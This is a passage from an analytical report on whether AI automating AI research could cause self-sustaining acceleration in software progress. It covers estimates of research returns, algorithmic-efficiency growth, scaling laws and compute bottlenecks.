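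The same error affects any regression of efficiency on training compute. Doubling the compute estimate halves the efficiency estimate, so errors in the compute estimate create a spurious negative correlation between the two.

Estimates of the residual can vary widely. Erdil and colleagues describe two estimates of China's productivity growth after 1978, one of 3.6 per cent a year and the other close to zero. They differ mainly because they use different figures for economic output. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports that estimates of the rate of progress in AI efficiency differ by an order of magnitude, and attributes 45 per cent of its uncertainty about a software-driven explosion to this rate.

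Perfect measurements would not solve the problem if the formula were wrong. Dividing by training compute assumes that capability depends on A × C_T. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme alternative,

I = min(A, C_T) × C_T,

in which better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to use them. Suppose A and C_T both start at 1 and grow fourfold a year. Capability grows 16-fold a year, and dividing by compute correctly gives fourfold growth in efficiency. An analyst who used the standard formula would then predict that capability would keep growing fourfold a year if compute stopped growing. In the alternative model, capability would stop growing immediately. The two formulas fit the record equally well but disagree about exactly the case that matters for self-sustaining acceleration.

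### Measurement error, instruments and breaks in trend

Random errors in measuring an input usually make its estimated elasticity too small. In a simple regression, the elasticity is multiplied by V/(V + v), where V is the variance of the true logged input and v is the variance of the error. If v is 4 per cent of V, an elasticity of 0.6 is estimated as 0.58.

Measurement error biases the estimates much more when inputs trend together. If compute and data have a correlation of 0.98, only about 4 per cent of the variation in compute is independent of data. The same small error in measuring compute then halves its estimated elasticity, and the regression attributes most of the missing effect to data.

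Errors in measured capability are harder to correct, because capability appears on both sides of the regression for p. A score that is too high raises the measured pace in the interval before it and lowers the pace in the interval after it. The direction of the bias therefore depends on whether the regression pairs each pace with capability at the start or the end of its interval.

Jafari and colleagues suggest smoothing the data or using an instrument, which is something that changes one input but affects progress only through that input. The elasticity of Y to X is then

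Cov(ln Y, ln Z) / Cov(ln X, ln Z),

where Z is the instrument. If an unexpected delay in chip deliveries reduces logged compute by 0.4 and logged progress by 0.12, the elasticity is 0.3. This would be wrong if the delay also led the laboratory to postpone hiring. Falling chip prices are a poor instrument for a similar reason, since they have trended along with almost everything else in AI. Separate estimates for several inputs would need at least one instrument for each, and Jafari and colleagues do not identify any.

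A break in trend can also look like feedback. Suppose capability grows at a continuous rate of 50 per cent a year for four years and then, because of outside investment, at 95 per cent a year for two years. The exponent is one in each period. A single regression over all six years gives an exponent of 1.24, because the faster growth came when capability was already higher.

Jafari and colleagues recommend testing for breaks and estimating each period separately. This avoids the false 1.24, but splitting the data into periods of nearly constant growth could hide a real acceleration. Sudden jumps are common in software. For example, the chess program Stockfish became much more efficient in 2020 when its developers introduced neural networks. Erdil and colleagues warn that a statistical model without jumps can give biased estimates for such a series.

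### The choice of capability scale

The ECI record gives a feedback exponent of zero if capability is measured in ECI points and one if it is measured as e^ECI. Raising the capability measure to a positive power also changes the exponent, but keeps it on the same side of one. If J = I^k and dI/dt = aI^p, the exponent for J is 1 + (p − 1)/k. An exponential change of scale can move the exponent across one. If the ECI itself grew with an exponent of 0.5, e^ECI would have an exponent slightly above one.

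The output in Jones's equation could be a measure X, its logarithm or its exponential. Erdil and colleagues propose using whichever one eventually grows exponentially when research inputs grow exponentially. This convention is reasonable, but it assumes steady growth in choosing the scale, so the data cannot then be used to test that assumption.

Jafari and colleagues claim that their exponent survives any change from I to aI + b, where a is positive. Multiplying by a is harmless, but adding b is not. If J = I + b, the two scales have the same pace of improvement in points, but one per cent of J is a different number of points from one per cent of I. The exponent becomes

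p_J = p_I × (I + b)/I.

Suppose the best ECI score rises from 150 to 165 and the pace increases from 14 to 16 points a year. The exponent is ln(16/14) / ln(165/150), or 1.40. If Epoch had set the scale 100 points lower, the scores would be 50 and 65 and the exponent would be 0.51. Only differences between ECI scores have meaning, so the index can't be used to choose between the two exponents.

The effect of b fades as capability approaches infinity, so the blow-up theorem still holds after the change. But the proposed test is no longer valid, because it uses finite data, which b still affects. The scale that Jafari and colleagues prefer also sets capability to zero at a reference date, where ln I is undefined.

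Cunningham and colleagues avoid the problem by estimating the whole effect of efficiency on research effort, through capability, so the capability scale cancels out. They estimate from Epoch's data that 1 per cent more efficiency raises e^ECI by about 6.5 per cent, assuming that efficiency and training compute have the same effect. The table combines this figure with an invented one, a 5 per cent rise in research effort for each ECI point, and evaluates each scale at an ECI of 150.

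| Capability scale | ε(I\|A) | ε(R\|I) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| e^ECI | 6.5 | 0.05 | 0.325 |
| ECI | 0.043 | 7.5 | 0.325 |
| ECI − 100 | 0.13 | 2.5 | 0.325 |

Multiplying the product by the return to research gives the strength of the core loop, which is also the same on every scale. The scale cancels only if both elasticities use the same capability measure. It would not cancel if one were estimated with ECI and the other with a different benchmark.

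*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses a similar cancellation for the level of technology, which has no natural unit in its model. Rescaling technology changes the elasticities of efficiency and research difficulty by the same factor, so the paper estimates their ratio, in which the factor cancels.

The cancellation applies to acceleration in algorithmic efficiency. For capability, the test also includes the superelasticity described earlier, divided here by the gap, 1 − ε(Ȧ|A). On the e^ECI scale, the added term is about zero because the ECI has risen roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute. On the scale that subtracts 100 points, it is −0.26 when the ECI is 150 and self-feedback is 0.5. A core loop with a strength of 1.1 would make capability's growth rate rise on the first scale and fall on the second, even though algorithmic efficiency accelerates in both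 cases.

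## How strong the algorithmic loop is, and whether software alone could sustain acceleration

The core loop, in which better algorithms produce better AI researchers, needs no new chips. Eth and Davidson ask whether progress would still accelerate if AI automated all of AI research and the stock of hardware then stayed fixed. They call such acceleration a software intelligence explosion, where software means everything except hardware, including model architectures, training methods, data, and the prompts and tools that developers add to a finished model. They put its probability at 30 to 60 per cent under these conditions, provided social factors don't prevent it.

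Eth and Davidson start from the fact that training a model takes far more computation than running a copy of it. They estimate that in 2025 the chips needed to train a frontier system could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies, and they expect that number to reach many millions within a few years. The first systems that can do all of AI research may think slowly. If they need thousands of seconds to match one second of expert thought, ten million copies will do the work of only a few thousand people, but efficiency gains would soon make them faster.

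A larger workforce speeds up research once. To keep accelerating, the loop has to add research labour faster than discoveries become harder to make.

### What r measures

Eth and Davidson summarise this race in one number, r, the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done doubles. They count software as doubled when the same chips can do as much research as twice as many copies of the earlier model would have done. An algorithm that halves the compute needed to run a model meets this definition, and so does a more capable model that helps research as much as doubling the number of copies would.

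We can relate r to the return to research through Jones's equation. Let A be the level of software and R total research effort, and suppose at first that twice the effort finds improvements twice as fast (λ = 1). Then

Ȧ = R × A^(1−β), which is the same as d(A^β)/dt = βR.

A^β therefore grows in proportion to the sum of all past research, so A doubles 1/β times whenever that sum doubles. If λ is below one and effort grows exponentially, A doubles λ/β times instead. The ratio λ/β is the return to research.

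The return to research and r differ only in how they measure output. The return to research usually counts doublings of training efficiency, while r counts doublings of research labour. If each doubling of training efficiency is worth two doublings of labour, a return of 0.7 becomes an r of 1.4. So when experimental compute is fixed, r is the strength of the whole core loop as Cunningham and colleagues define it, and their return to research is one factor in that strength.

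Once AI does all the research, R is proportional to A. Substituting A for R makes Ȧ proportional to A^(1+λ−β), so the feedback exponent is

1 + λ − β = 1 + λ(1 − 1/r).

It exceeds one exactly when r does. But r is not itself the feedback exponent, and the two can be far apart.

After automation, each doubling of software also doubles the AI labour available for the next one. If r is 0.7, software doubles when cumulative research has doubled 1/0.7 times, or grown 2.69-fold. Each doubling therefore requires 2.69 times as much research as the one before and, with twice the labour, takes 2.69/2 = 1.35 times as long. If r is 3, each doubling requires only 1.26 times as much research as the last and takes 63 per cent as long.

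| Doubling of software | Days if r = 0.7 | Days if r = 1 | Days if r = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Second | 41 | 30 | 19 |
| Third | 55 | 30 | 12 |
| Fourth | 74 | 30 | 7.6 |
| Fifth | 100 | 30 | 4.8 |
| All five | 300 | 152 | 74 |

With r at 3, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 82 days, though in reality r would fall long before then. With r at 0.7, progress slows over time, but software still improves about 30-fold in the first year. Eth and Davidson roughly compare this to the pace of all AI progress in 2025, including gains from more hardware. A loop too weak to sustain acceleration could therefore still produce a year of very fast progress in systems that can already do AI research.

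The table's figures are calculated as if research divided perfectly among any number of AI workers (λ = 1). If λ were 0.3, each doubling at an r of 3 would take 87 per cent as long as the last, and the divergence would come after about 235 days. At an r of 0.7, the lower λ would make progress fade more slowly.

### Returns in past research

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) is the best-known study of returns across industries. Cunningham and colleagues cite it as their source for self-feedback well below one in traditional industries. Self-feedback below one means only that β is above zero. Since r can then take any positive value, the finding doesn't show that an automated loop would fade too.

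Ideas for better computer chips have become harder to find, but slowly enough that research has continued to bring large price reductions. Eth and Davidson report an earlier estimate by Davidson that the price of computing has historically halved about seven times for each doubling of cumulative research spending, and about five times for AI chips between 2006 and 2022. If λ is 1, a return of five corresponds to a self-feedback of 0.8. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because they include savings that came from factory experience and larger production runs rather than research. Chips are also not typical. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) notes that returns in most fields diminish more steeply than in software.

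The main source for software itself is Erdil and colleagues, who fitted the idea-production equation to records of progress in five fields. In computer vision, they measured research effort by counting authors who had published on both computer vision and deep learning. The next table gives their 90 per cent intervals for four of the fields, with the central estimates that Eth and Davidson report.

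| Field | Central estimate of the return | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, training efficiency | 1.4 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning, data efficiency | 1.6 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Solvers for logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

Only the interval for satisfiability solvers is entirely above one. These programs look for values that make a logical formula true. Neither they nor linear programming solvers typically use deep learning, the method behind current AI. The reinforcement learning estimate does concern deep learning, but it measures savings in training data, not computation.

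The fifth field, computer chess, has the best data. For the chess program Stockfish, Erdil and colleagues estimate a return of 0.825, which is below one. They also find statistically significant evidence that research effort affected progress in chess at all (p = 0.004), but they call this evidence weak because they could not correct for influence in the other direction, such as rapid progress attracting more effort.

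They also found that the naive ratio of growth rates overestimates the return for chess, probably by a lot. Eth and Davidson use the same method for algorithms in general. The median family of algorithms became about 28 per cent more efficient a year on large problems, while the number of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States grew by about 7 per cent a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a return of four, which Eth and Davidson advise readers to take with "an especially large grain of salt".

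The computer vision estimate is therefore the most relevant of these. If its uncertainty is roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, its interval implies about an 85 per cent chance that the return exceeds one. However, this figure accounts only for uncertainty within the statistical model. The number of authors may be a poor measure of effort and, more importantly, all the data come from a period when computing power was growing quickly.

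### How fast algorithmic efficiency is growing

Language models are more likely than vision systems to automate AI research, but for language models Eth and Davidson can cite only a preliminary internal analysis by Epoch AI, which suggests a return at least as high as in computer vision. Otherwise researchers have to rely on the ratio of growth rates. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort triples each year, because staff numbers and experimental compute have each grown at roughly that rate.

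Estimates of yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency range from 1.5-fold to tenfold. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) find that pretraining became 1.5 times as efficient each year at small scale and 2.5 times at the scale of frontier models. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimate a threefold yearly gain for pretraining. For the entire training stack, including the stages after pretraining, Whitfill and colleagues (2025) estimate 3.5-fold a year and Ho (2026) estimates tenfold. Eth and Davidson settle on efficiency doubling every six months, or growing fourfold a year, for both training and running models.

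| Estimate | What it measures | Efficiency gain per year | Return if effort triples each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | pretraining at small scale | 1.5-fold | 0.37 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | pretraining at frontier scale | 2.5-fold | 0.83 |
| Ho and colleagues | pretraining | 3-fold | 1.00 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | entire training stack | 3.5-fold | 1.14 |
| Eth and Davidson | training and running models | 4-fold | 1.26 |
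| Ho | entire training stack | 10-fold | 2.10 |

The return in the last column is the logarithm of the yearly gain divided by the logarithm of three. Each doubling of the yearly gain adds 0.63 to the return, so a disagreement about growth rates becomes a disagreement about whether the return is above or below one. Differences in scope explain only part of the disagreement. The estimates of 3.5-fold and tenfold both cover the entire stack, but the first gives a return just above one and the second a return above two.

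Individual estimates are uncertain too. The language-model analysis behind the threefold figure gives a doubling time of about eight months, with a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 14 months. That interval corresponds to yearly gains between 1.8-fold and 5.3-fold, and to returns between 0.54 and 1.51.

The returns in the table depend just as much on the tripling of effort. If effort doubled each year instead, they would all be 58 per cent higher. If it grew fivefold, they would all be 32 per cent lower, and the return for the tenfold estimate would fall from 2.10 to 1.43. Combining a recent estimate of efficiency growth with an older estimate of effort growth is therefore risky, because laboratories have been rapidly increasing their use of AI in research.

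A broader measure of efficiency, such as price, can also include gains that don't come from software. Eth and Davidson mention an informal analysis in which the price of running a language model of a given ability halved every 3.6 months, or fell about tenfold a year. They attribute most of the fall to software, but cheaper hardware and smaller profit margins also contributed.

### From 1.4 to 1.2

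None of these returns is a direct estimate of r for a closed software loop, because they measure efficiency rather than research labour and come from years when compute was growing. Eth and Davidson use judgement to convert them. They raise the range to about 1 to 4 to account for improvements made after pretraining and gains in capability, each of which might double r. They then lower it to about 0.5 to 2 because fixed hardware would limit experiments.

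Forethought goes through the conversion step by step, starting from the return in computer vision.

| Step | Change | r after the step |
|---|---|---|
| Training efficiency in computer vision | – | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes models more capable | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Improvements after pretraining | × 1.45 | 4 |
| Experimental compute stops growing | × 0.75 | 3 |
| No larger hardware for which to invent new algorithms | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
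| Returns decline before AI automates research | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

The first step is to estimate how many extra copies of a model would be as useful as a model trained with twice the effective compute. Small machine-learning experiments suggest that doubling effective training compute is worth about 1.7 doublings of the number of copies, and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. Forethought chooses 2. The second step adds the gains from fine-tuning, prompting and tools, which can also let a model think faster.

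The factor of 9/16 comes from two studies of image recognition. Epoch AI found that training efficiency doubled every 9 months, while OpenAI, holding performance fixed, found that it doubled every 16 months. Forethought uses the slower rate to estimate progress when researchers can't get easy gains by moving to larger hardware. The last step assumes that r declines steadily to zero as software approaches its limits, and that three of the remaining ten orders of magnitude of improvement will be used up by 2030.

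The result is a median r of 1.2. Forethought sets a range from a third of the median to three times the median, or 0.4 to 3.6, and spreads the probability evenly across it on a logarithmic scale. This gives a probability of about 60 per cent that r is above one, but that figure follows from the chosen median and width. A median of 0.8 with the same threefold range on either side would give 40 per cent.

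Small changes to the steps would produce a median that low. Using the 1.7 from the machine-learning experiments instead of 2 lowers the final estimate to 1.02. The allowance for experimental compute matters more. In Forethought's own model, AI labour and experimental compute each have an elasticity of 0.5 in research effort. If both had been growing equally fast, stopping the growth of compute would halve r instead of reducing it by a quarter, and the final estimate would be 0.8. Forethought defends the smaller cut by arguing that the most important experiments are nearly as large as the biggest training runs, so growing compute never let laboratories run many more of them. Whether the median is above or below one depends on how far that is true.

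Forethought also checks whether the result depends on how it converts capability into copies. Counting only reductions in the compute needed to run models, it starts from 1.4, lowers this to about 1, and then raises it to between 1 and 2 to include other ways of reducing that compute. It concludes that r is still fairly likely to exceed one. But this check leaves out the last three steps in the table, which together cut the main estimate from 4 to 1.2. The same proportional cut would reduce the range of 1 to 2 to about 0.3 to 0.6. The case for acceleration therefore depends on models becoming better researchers as well as more numerous.

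In its earlier note, Forethought put the probability that the software loop alone sustains acceleration at about 50 per cent. This falls within Eth and Davidson's range of 30 to 60 per cent, but the forecasts are not independent because they all rely on the same study by Erdil and colleagues, especially its computer vision estimate.

### A jump in speed or a lasting acceleration

An r of 1.2 would produce only slight acceleration. In the model Forethought simulates, research effort is L^α × C_X^(1−α), where L now stands for AI labour and C_X is fixed experimental compute. The feedback exponent is then 1 + λα(1 − 1/r). Forethought's median values are 0.6 for λ and 0.5 for α, so with r at 1.2 the exponent is only 1.05, and each doubling of software takes about 3 per cent less time than the one before.

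Even this slight acceleration would end early. Forethought's median assumption is that training efficiency can improve by 11 orders of magnitude after automation, with r declining steadily along the way. If r starts at 1.2, it falls to one after a sixth of those orders of magnitude, when training efficiency has improved about 70-fold. If each doubling of training efficiency counts as two doublings of software, as Forethought assumes, the pace of progress rises by only about a quarter before r reaches one, and then falls.

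The initial jump in the pace of software progress is much larger. Forethought's model replaces each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast. In the model, the extra systems make software progress 2.8 times as fast and the extra speed multiplies that by 5.5, for a combined speed-up of about 15 times. Surveys of AI researchers imply speed-ups of 10 or 28 times, depending on how the question is asked. Forethought uses a more cautious median of 8, partly because less capable AI may already have delivered some of the gain.

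With median values, nearly all the extra speed comes from automation itself rather than the loop. This helps explain why Forethought's full simulation gives a probability of about 60 per cent that software alone would compress more than three years of overall AI progress into one, but about 20 per cent for more than ten years. Three years of overall progress here means six years of software progress, because Forethought attributes half of recent gains to software. The three-year result requires a large jump in speed from automation and returns that don't collapse, and the ten-year result also requires r to stay high through much more software progress.

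### How far returns could fall

Returns to software research must eventually reach zero, because there is a limit to how good a program a fixed set of chips can run. Eth and Davidson see no reason to expect this limit to be just above the level of the first systems that can automate AI research. They argue that humans, similarly, were merely the first species clever enough to do science. They also think acceleration is more likely if automation comes early, because researchers will have used up fewer of the easy gains.

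Forethought estimates how much more efficient AI training could become by comparing it with human learning. It estimates that human learning from birth to adulthood requires about 10^24 operations, and guesses that training the first fully automated AI researcher will take 10^28. Matching the human brain's efficiency would then allow a further 10,000-fold gain, with an uncertainty range of 100-fold to a million-fold.

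Forethought then estimates how much better than a brain a learning system could be. A brain has some 10^14 connections but takes in only about 10^9 pieces of data in 30 years, far fewer than would be ideal for a language model of that size. Much of what people learn is irrelevant to their work, and much of it is badly explained. Brain cells also adjust their connections using only local information, while a training algorithm can adjust a whole network at once. Forethought's rough guesses for advantages like these add up to between 4 and 14 factors of ten, and it lowers the upper figure to 10 to avoid counting the same gain twice. This makes the total distance 6 to 16 factors of ten.

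Forethought acknowledges that these numbers are educated guesses, and the record covers only a small part of the range. Cunningham and colleagues report a 700-fold gain in training GPT-2 from 2019 to 2026, which is still less than three factors of ten. Erdil and Barnett (2025), whom Forethought cites as sceptics, doubt that a software intelligence explosion would last for more than one factor of ten.

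How r falls to zero matters as much as how far away that point is. Forethought assumes that r declines steadily, but says it could instead stay high until close to the limit, or fall early because further gains need experiments too large for the available chips.

Another objection is that weaker AI systems will have found many of the easy improvements before full automation. Forethought tests this with a version of the model in which AI assistance builds up over five years. The probability of compressing at least three years of progress into one barely changes, at 59 per cent. The probability for ten years rises from 18 to 32 per cent, because this version starts earlier, when software is further from its limits, and so uses a higher median r of 1.7. This version still counts the easy improvements, some of which people and AI make together.

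### Work that more AI researchers may not speed up

The definition of r for the closed loop assumes that AI can do every research task. If it can't, a high r estimated from human researchers is weak evidence of what a growing AI workforce would achieve. Eth and Davidson point out that if AI did 95 per cent of the work, the human researchers could all move to the remaining 5 per cent, which would then receive 20 times as much effort. That is a large gain, but if every project needs both kinds of work, a fixed number of people could increase research output at most 20-fold.

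Research taste, the ability to choose which ideas are worth trying, is the obvious candidate for work that stays with people, but the evidence that Cunningham and colleagues collect is mixed. Reviewers have rated AI-written research ideas highly compared with human ones, but a study of autonomous research attempts found weaknesses in both taste and execution. Developers reported in 2026 that their models outperformed people given 8 to 40 hours on optimisation problems but often failed at complex debugging. Taste does not look like a permanent human advantage in an Anthropic comparison of research decisions, where its Claude Mythos Preview model beat human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 per cent for Claude models from 2025.

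A different worry is that AI can do the work but quickly runs out of improvements it can find. Cunningham and colleagues say that many people have informally noticed these diminishing returns when AI agents optimise algorithms on their own. Cunningham and Shetty (2026) formalise this observation in *An apple-picking model of AI R&D*, and it fits the early levelling-off in the NanoGPT experiment.

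A simple calculation, separate from their model, shows how the loop would slow if each generation of AI ran out of improvements early. Suppose one generation can double algorithmic efficiency but then gets stuck, however many copies work on the problem. The next generation is more capable and finds some improvements that the first missed. If these are worth half a doubling, the following generation's a quarter, and so on, efficiency never rises more than fourfold in total. Running more copies only makes each generation get stuck sooner. If each generation could instead find another full doubling, progress would continue for as long as that remained true, at a speed that depended on how quickly developers could train the next generation.

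Estimates of r can't distinguish these cases, because they treat a better researcher as equivalent to some number of extra copies. That equivalence may hold for small changes but not for large ones. If a thousand copies of a system keep finding the same few improvements, a return estimated from a growing population of human researchers will overstate how much the copies can contribute. The loop would then depend mainly on how much each gain in capability widens the range of improvements AI can find, which nobody has yet measured for frontier training.

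## Whether better algorithms need more compute

A shortage of chips could stall AI researchers even if they still had plenty of ideas. Researchers use training compute, C_T, to turn algorithms into a model, and some algorithms may be worth little without a great deal of it. They use experimental compute, C_X, to find out which algorithms work. Both kinds of compute grew throughout the period used to estimate the returns to research, so the estimates may overstate what algorithms could achieve on a fixed stock of chips.

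### What more training compute buys

Researchers describe the effect of training compute with scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to many training runs of different sizes. The best known comes from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), who trained a language model called Chinchilla. Their formula for a model's loss in predicting text is

loss = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28,

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the training data. The constant 1.69 is the irreducible loss, which remains however large the model is, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Training takes about 6ND operations, so a laboratory with a fixed budget has to trade a larger model against more data.

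With 10^22 operations, the best choice is about 5 billion parameters and 320 billion tokens, which gives a predicted loss of 2.14. Ten times as much compute lowers the loss to about 2.0, and another tenfold increase lowers it to 1.91. If the laboratory always splits its budget well, the part of the loss above 1.69 shrinks in proportion to C_T^(−0.154), so halving that part takes about 90 times as much compute.

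Later work changed these numbers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports that Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the Chinchilla data in 2024 and found an irreducible loss of 1.8. A model with a loss of 2.0 could then lower its loss by at most 0.2, instead of 0.31. Studies using other text found compute exponents of 0.092 to 0.106, and Gundlach and colleagues found 0.093. With that exponent, halving the reducible loss takes about 1,700 times as much compute, instead of 90 times. The exponent depends on the text and on how it is split into tokens, so no single value applies to all training.

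Loss also differs from capability. Cunningham and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 6.5, meaning that capability rises by about 6.5 ECI points for each 2.72-fold increase in training compute (one natural-log unit). A doubling therefore adds about 4.5 points, and a tenfold increase adds about 15. If efficiency gains count like extra compute, the recent rise of 14 points a year corresponds to effective compute growing about 8.6-fold a year, which is close to the tenfold growth that Genewein and colleagues estimate.

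Analysts estimate the slope by comparing existing models, and newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so the estimate's accuracy depends on how well they separate the two. Suppose training compute grows fourfold a year, efficiency doubles and the ECI rises by 14 points. Effective compute then grows eightfold, so the correct slope is 14/ln 8, or 6.7. An analyst who plotted scores against training compute alone would get 14/ln 4, or 10.1, because the plot would attribute the gains from better algorithms to compute.

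Even a perfectly measured slope would give only the effect of training compute on capability, ε(I|C_T). The core loop depends on the effect of better algorithms, ε(I|A), which has the same value if capability depends only on the product A × C_T. Cunningham and colleagues consider ε(I|A) the best-measured link in their condition, but they warn that the two effects can differ if algorithms improve faster at large scale than at small scale.

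How reinforcement learning scales with compute is also uncertain. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Cunningham and colleagues describe its scaling laws as largely unpublished. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) likewise finds no clean estimate of how the benefit of reinforcement learning changes with compute, but gives reasons to expect that larger models benefit more. A model has to succeed sometimes before it can learn from success. A model that solves a problem once in ten attempts will average about six successes in a batch of 64, but if it solves the problem once in 10,000 attempts, more than 99 per cent of such batches will contain none. Several studies have also found that small models stop improving at a much lower level than large ones.

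Ho and Berg (2025) estimate that moving from conventional to reasoning models is equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though reasoning models cost much more to run. On the 6.5-point slope, that would be worth 15 ECI points. But this single multiplier does not show whether the same methods would have helped a much smaller model.

### Algorithms that pay off only at scale

Gundlach and colleagues directly tested how algorithmic gains in pretraining depend on scale. They started with a small Transformer, the type of network behind current language models, and changed one component at a time: the activation function, how word order is encoded, how signals are normalised between layers, how the size of training steps is scheduled, and the optimiser that calculates those steps. For each change, they measured how much compute the model needed to reach the same loss, and most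 changes reduced that compute by less than half.

The savings also overlapped. Together, all the tested improvements made training 7.9 times as efficient as it was with an LSTM, the leading type of language network before the Transformer. Multiplying their separate effects gives a factor of 21.7. Estimates of algorithmic progress that multiply the gains claimed in individual papers could therefore be far too high.

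Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs of up to about 20 million parameters and Transformers of up to about 29 million. As compute (C_T) grew, the reducible loss fell in proportion to C_T^(−0.067) for LSTMs and C_T^(−0.093) for Transformers, so the Transformer's advantage grows with scale. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating the curves to the training budgets of 2017 gives a factor of 77. Later improvements to the Transformer help about equally at every size, since a version without four of them had an exponent of 0.089, close to the 0.093 with them.

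Splitting training compute better between parameters and data can also save more in larger runs. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers who had ten times as much compute to use about 5.4 times as many parameters and 1.9 times as much data. Under the newer Chinchilla formula, they would use 2.8 times as many parameters and 3.5 times as much data. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, this change reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.2 for a run of 10^20 operations, 3.4 for 10^22 and about 7 for 10^23.

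When Gundlach and colleagues extend these results to 2023 compute budgets, they get a 3,360-fold total efficiency gain since 2012. The change from LSTMs to Transformers contributes a factor of 352, the Chinchilla correction 3.7 and everything else 2.6. At small scale, multiplying the measured 7.9-fold gain by outside estimates for other improvements gives a total gain of only 76-fold.

| Gain from 2012 to 2023 | Total | Average per year |
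|---|---|---|
| Small training runs | 76-fold | 1.5-fold |
| Runs at 2023 budgets, reconstructed from experiments | 3,360-fold | 2.1-fold |
| Earlier estimate by Ho and colleagues from historical models | 22,000-fold | 2.5-fold |

Cunningham and colleagues cite yearly gains of 1.5-fold at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier, which match the top and bottom rows of the table. The experiments account for only a 2.1-fold yearly gain at the frontier. If research effort triples each year, that implies a return to research of about 0.67, compared with 0.83 for the 2.5-fold rate. The 2.1-fold figure leaves out improvements in data and in how text is split into tokens, which could explain much of the difference.

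The frontier figure is also extrapolated very far, because the training budget of 2023 was tens of thousands of times larger than that of the largest of these experiments. Narrowing the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25 per cent lowers the total from 3,360 to 485, and widening it by 25 per cent raises the total to 35,860, even when the curves still fit the measured losses at 10^16 operations. LSTMs might also scale better if researchers tuned them as carefully as they have tuned Transformers. But the two scale-dependent changes account for most of the reconstructed progress, on a logarithmic scale, throughout the range from 485 to 35,860.

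If training compute stopped growing, the Transformer would keep its advantage over the LSTM, but the advantage would stop widening. A yearly efficiency gain measured against an old design can therefore continue for years without any new invention. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. A series of ever larger models of this kind becomes about 63 per cent more efficient each year when measured against LSTMs, but its advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays constant at twofold.

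The constant twofold figure may be wrong. Forethought cites two studies in which the advantage of mixture-of-experts models grows with compute, one estimating a factor of 7 at 10^22 operations and the other a factor of 20 at 10^20. If these studies are right, even more of the historical progress depended on scale.

The extreme model mentioned earlier, I = min(A, C_T) × C_T, shows how this could affect the core loop. Let A and C_T both be 10, so that capability is 100. If automated researchers raise A to 1,000 without more compute, capability stays at 100. Doubling C_T to 20 then raises capability to 400. While A exceeds C_T, capability has an elasticity of two to training compute and zero to algorithms. An analyst who measured the elasticity to compute and assumed that the elasticity to algorithms was the same would wrongly conclude that the loop was strong.

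However, Cunningham and colleagues offer another explanation for the same record. Laboratories expected to have more compute each year, so they looked for algorithms that would use it well. They had little reason to look for algorithms that needed far more compute than they would have, and no way to test them. If compute stopped growing, researchers might try to make better use of small training runs, as academic groups already do to some extent. Rapid self-improvement could then still be possible on fixed compute.

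Researchers cannot test this reply against the historical record, because frontier compute grew throughout. The reply weakens the inference from slow progress at small scale, since the best-funded researchers were not trying to improve small models. But it doesn't show that enough small-scale improvements exist. Forethought points out that scale dependence could even favour a software intelligence explosion that began late. If each level of compute makes a new pool of algorithms useful, AI researchers who started with 10^32 operations per training run might find many algorithms that would have been useless at 10^27.

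### How far researchers can replace experiments

Even if an algorithm would work on the existing chips, someone has to identify it. Economists often describe how two inputs combine with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution function. For research effort R, made from experimental compute and researchers, it is

R = [γC_X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

Here γ is the weight on compute and σ is the elasticity of substitution. As σ approaches one, the formula approaches C_X^γ × L^(1−γ), the Cobb–Douglas form. In the next table, γ is 0.5, both inputs start at 1 and only the number of researchers increases.

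| Researchers | R if σ = 0 | R if σ = 0.5 | R if σ = 1 | R if σ = 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.82 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.98 | 10 | 35 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 2.00 | 32 | 330 |

If σ is 2.58, careful thought can largely replace experiments, and a thousand times as many researchers achieve 330 times as much, but if σ is 0.5, no number of extra researchers can more than double research effort. Adding 10 per cent more researchers has almost the same effect in the last three columns, so it is hard to tell from small changes in staffing which column is right.

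A σ below one puts a ceiling on research effort, but the ceiling may be high. It equals γ^(σ/(σ−1)) times the current level of effort. With σ at 0.8 and γ at 0.5, effort can rise 16-fold. If γ is only 0.1, it can rise 10,000-fold, which would leave room for an enormous acceleration before compute became the limit.

Whitfill and Wu combine this function with Jones's equation, Ȧ = R^λ A^(1−β), for a world in which AI can do all the work of human researchers. Better algorithms then let the same chips run more AI researchers, so L grows in proportion to A while C_X stays fixed. Their conditions for self-sustaining acceleration are:

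| Substitution | Condition |
|---|---|
| σ above 1 | λ > β |
| σ equal to 1 | λ(1 − γ) > β |
| σ below 1 | β < 0 |

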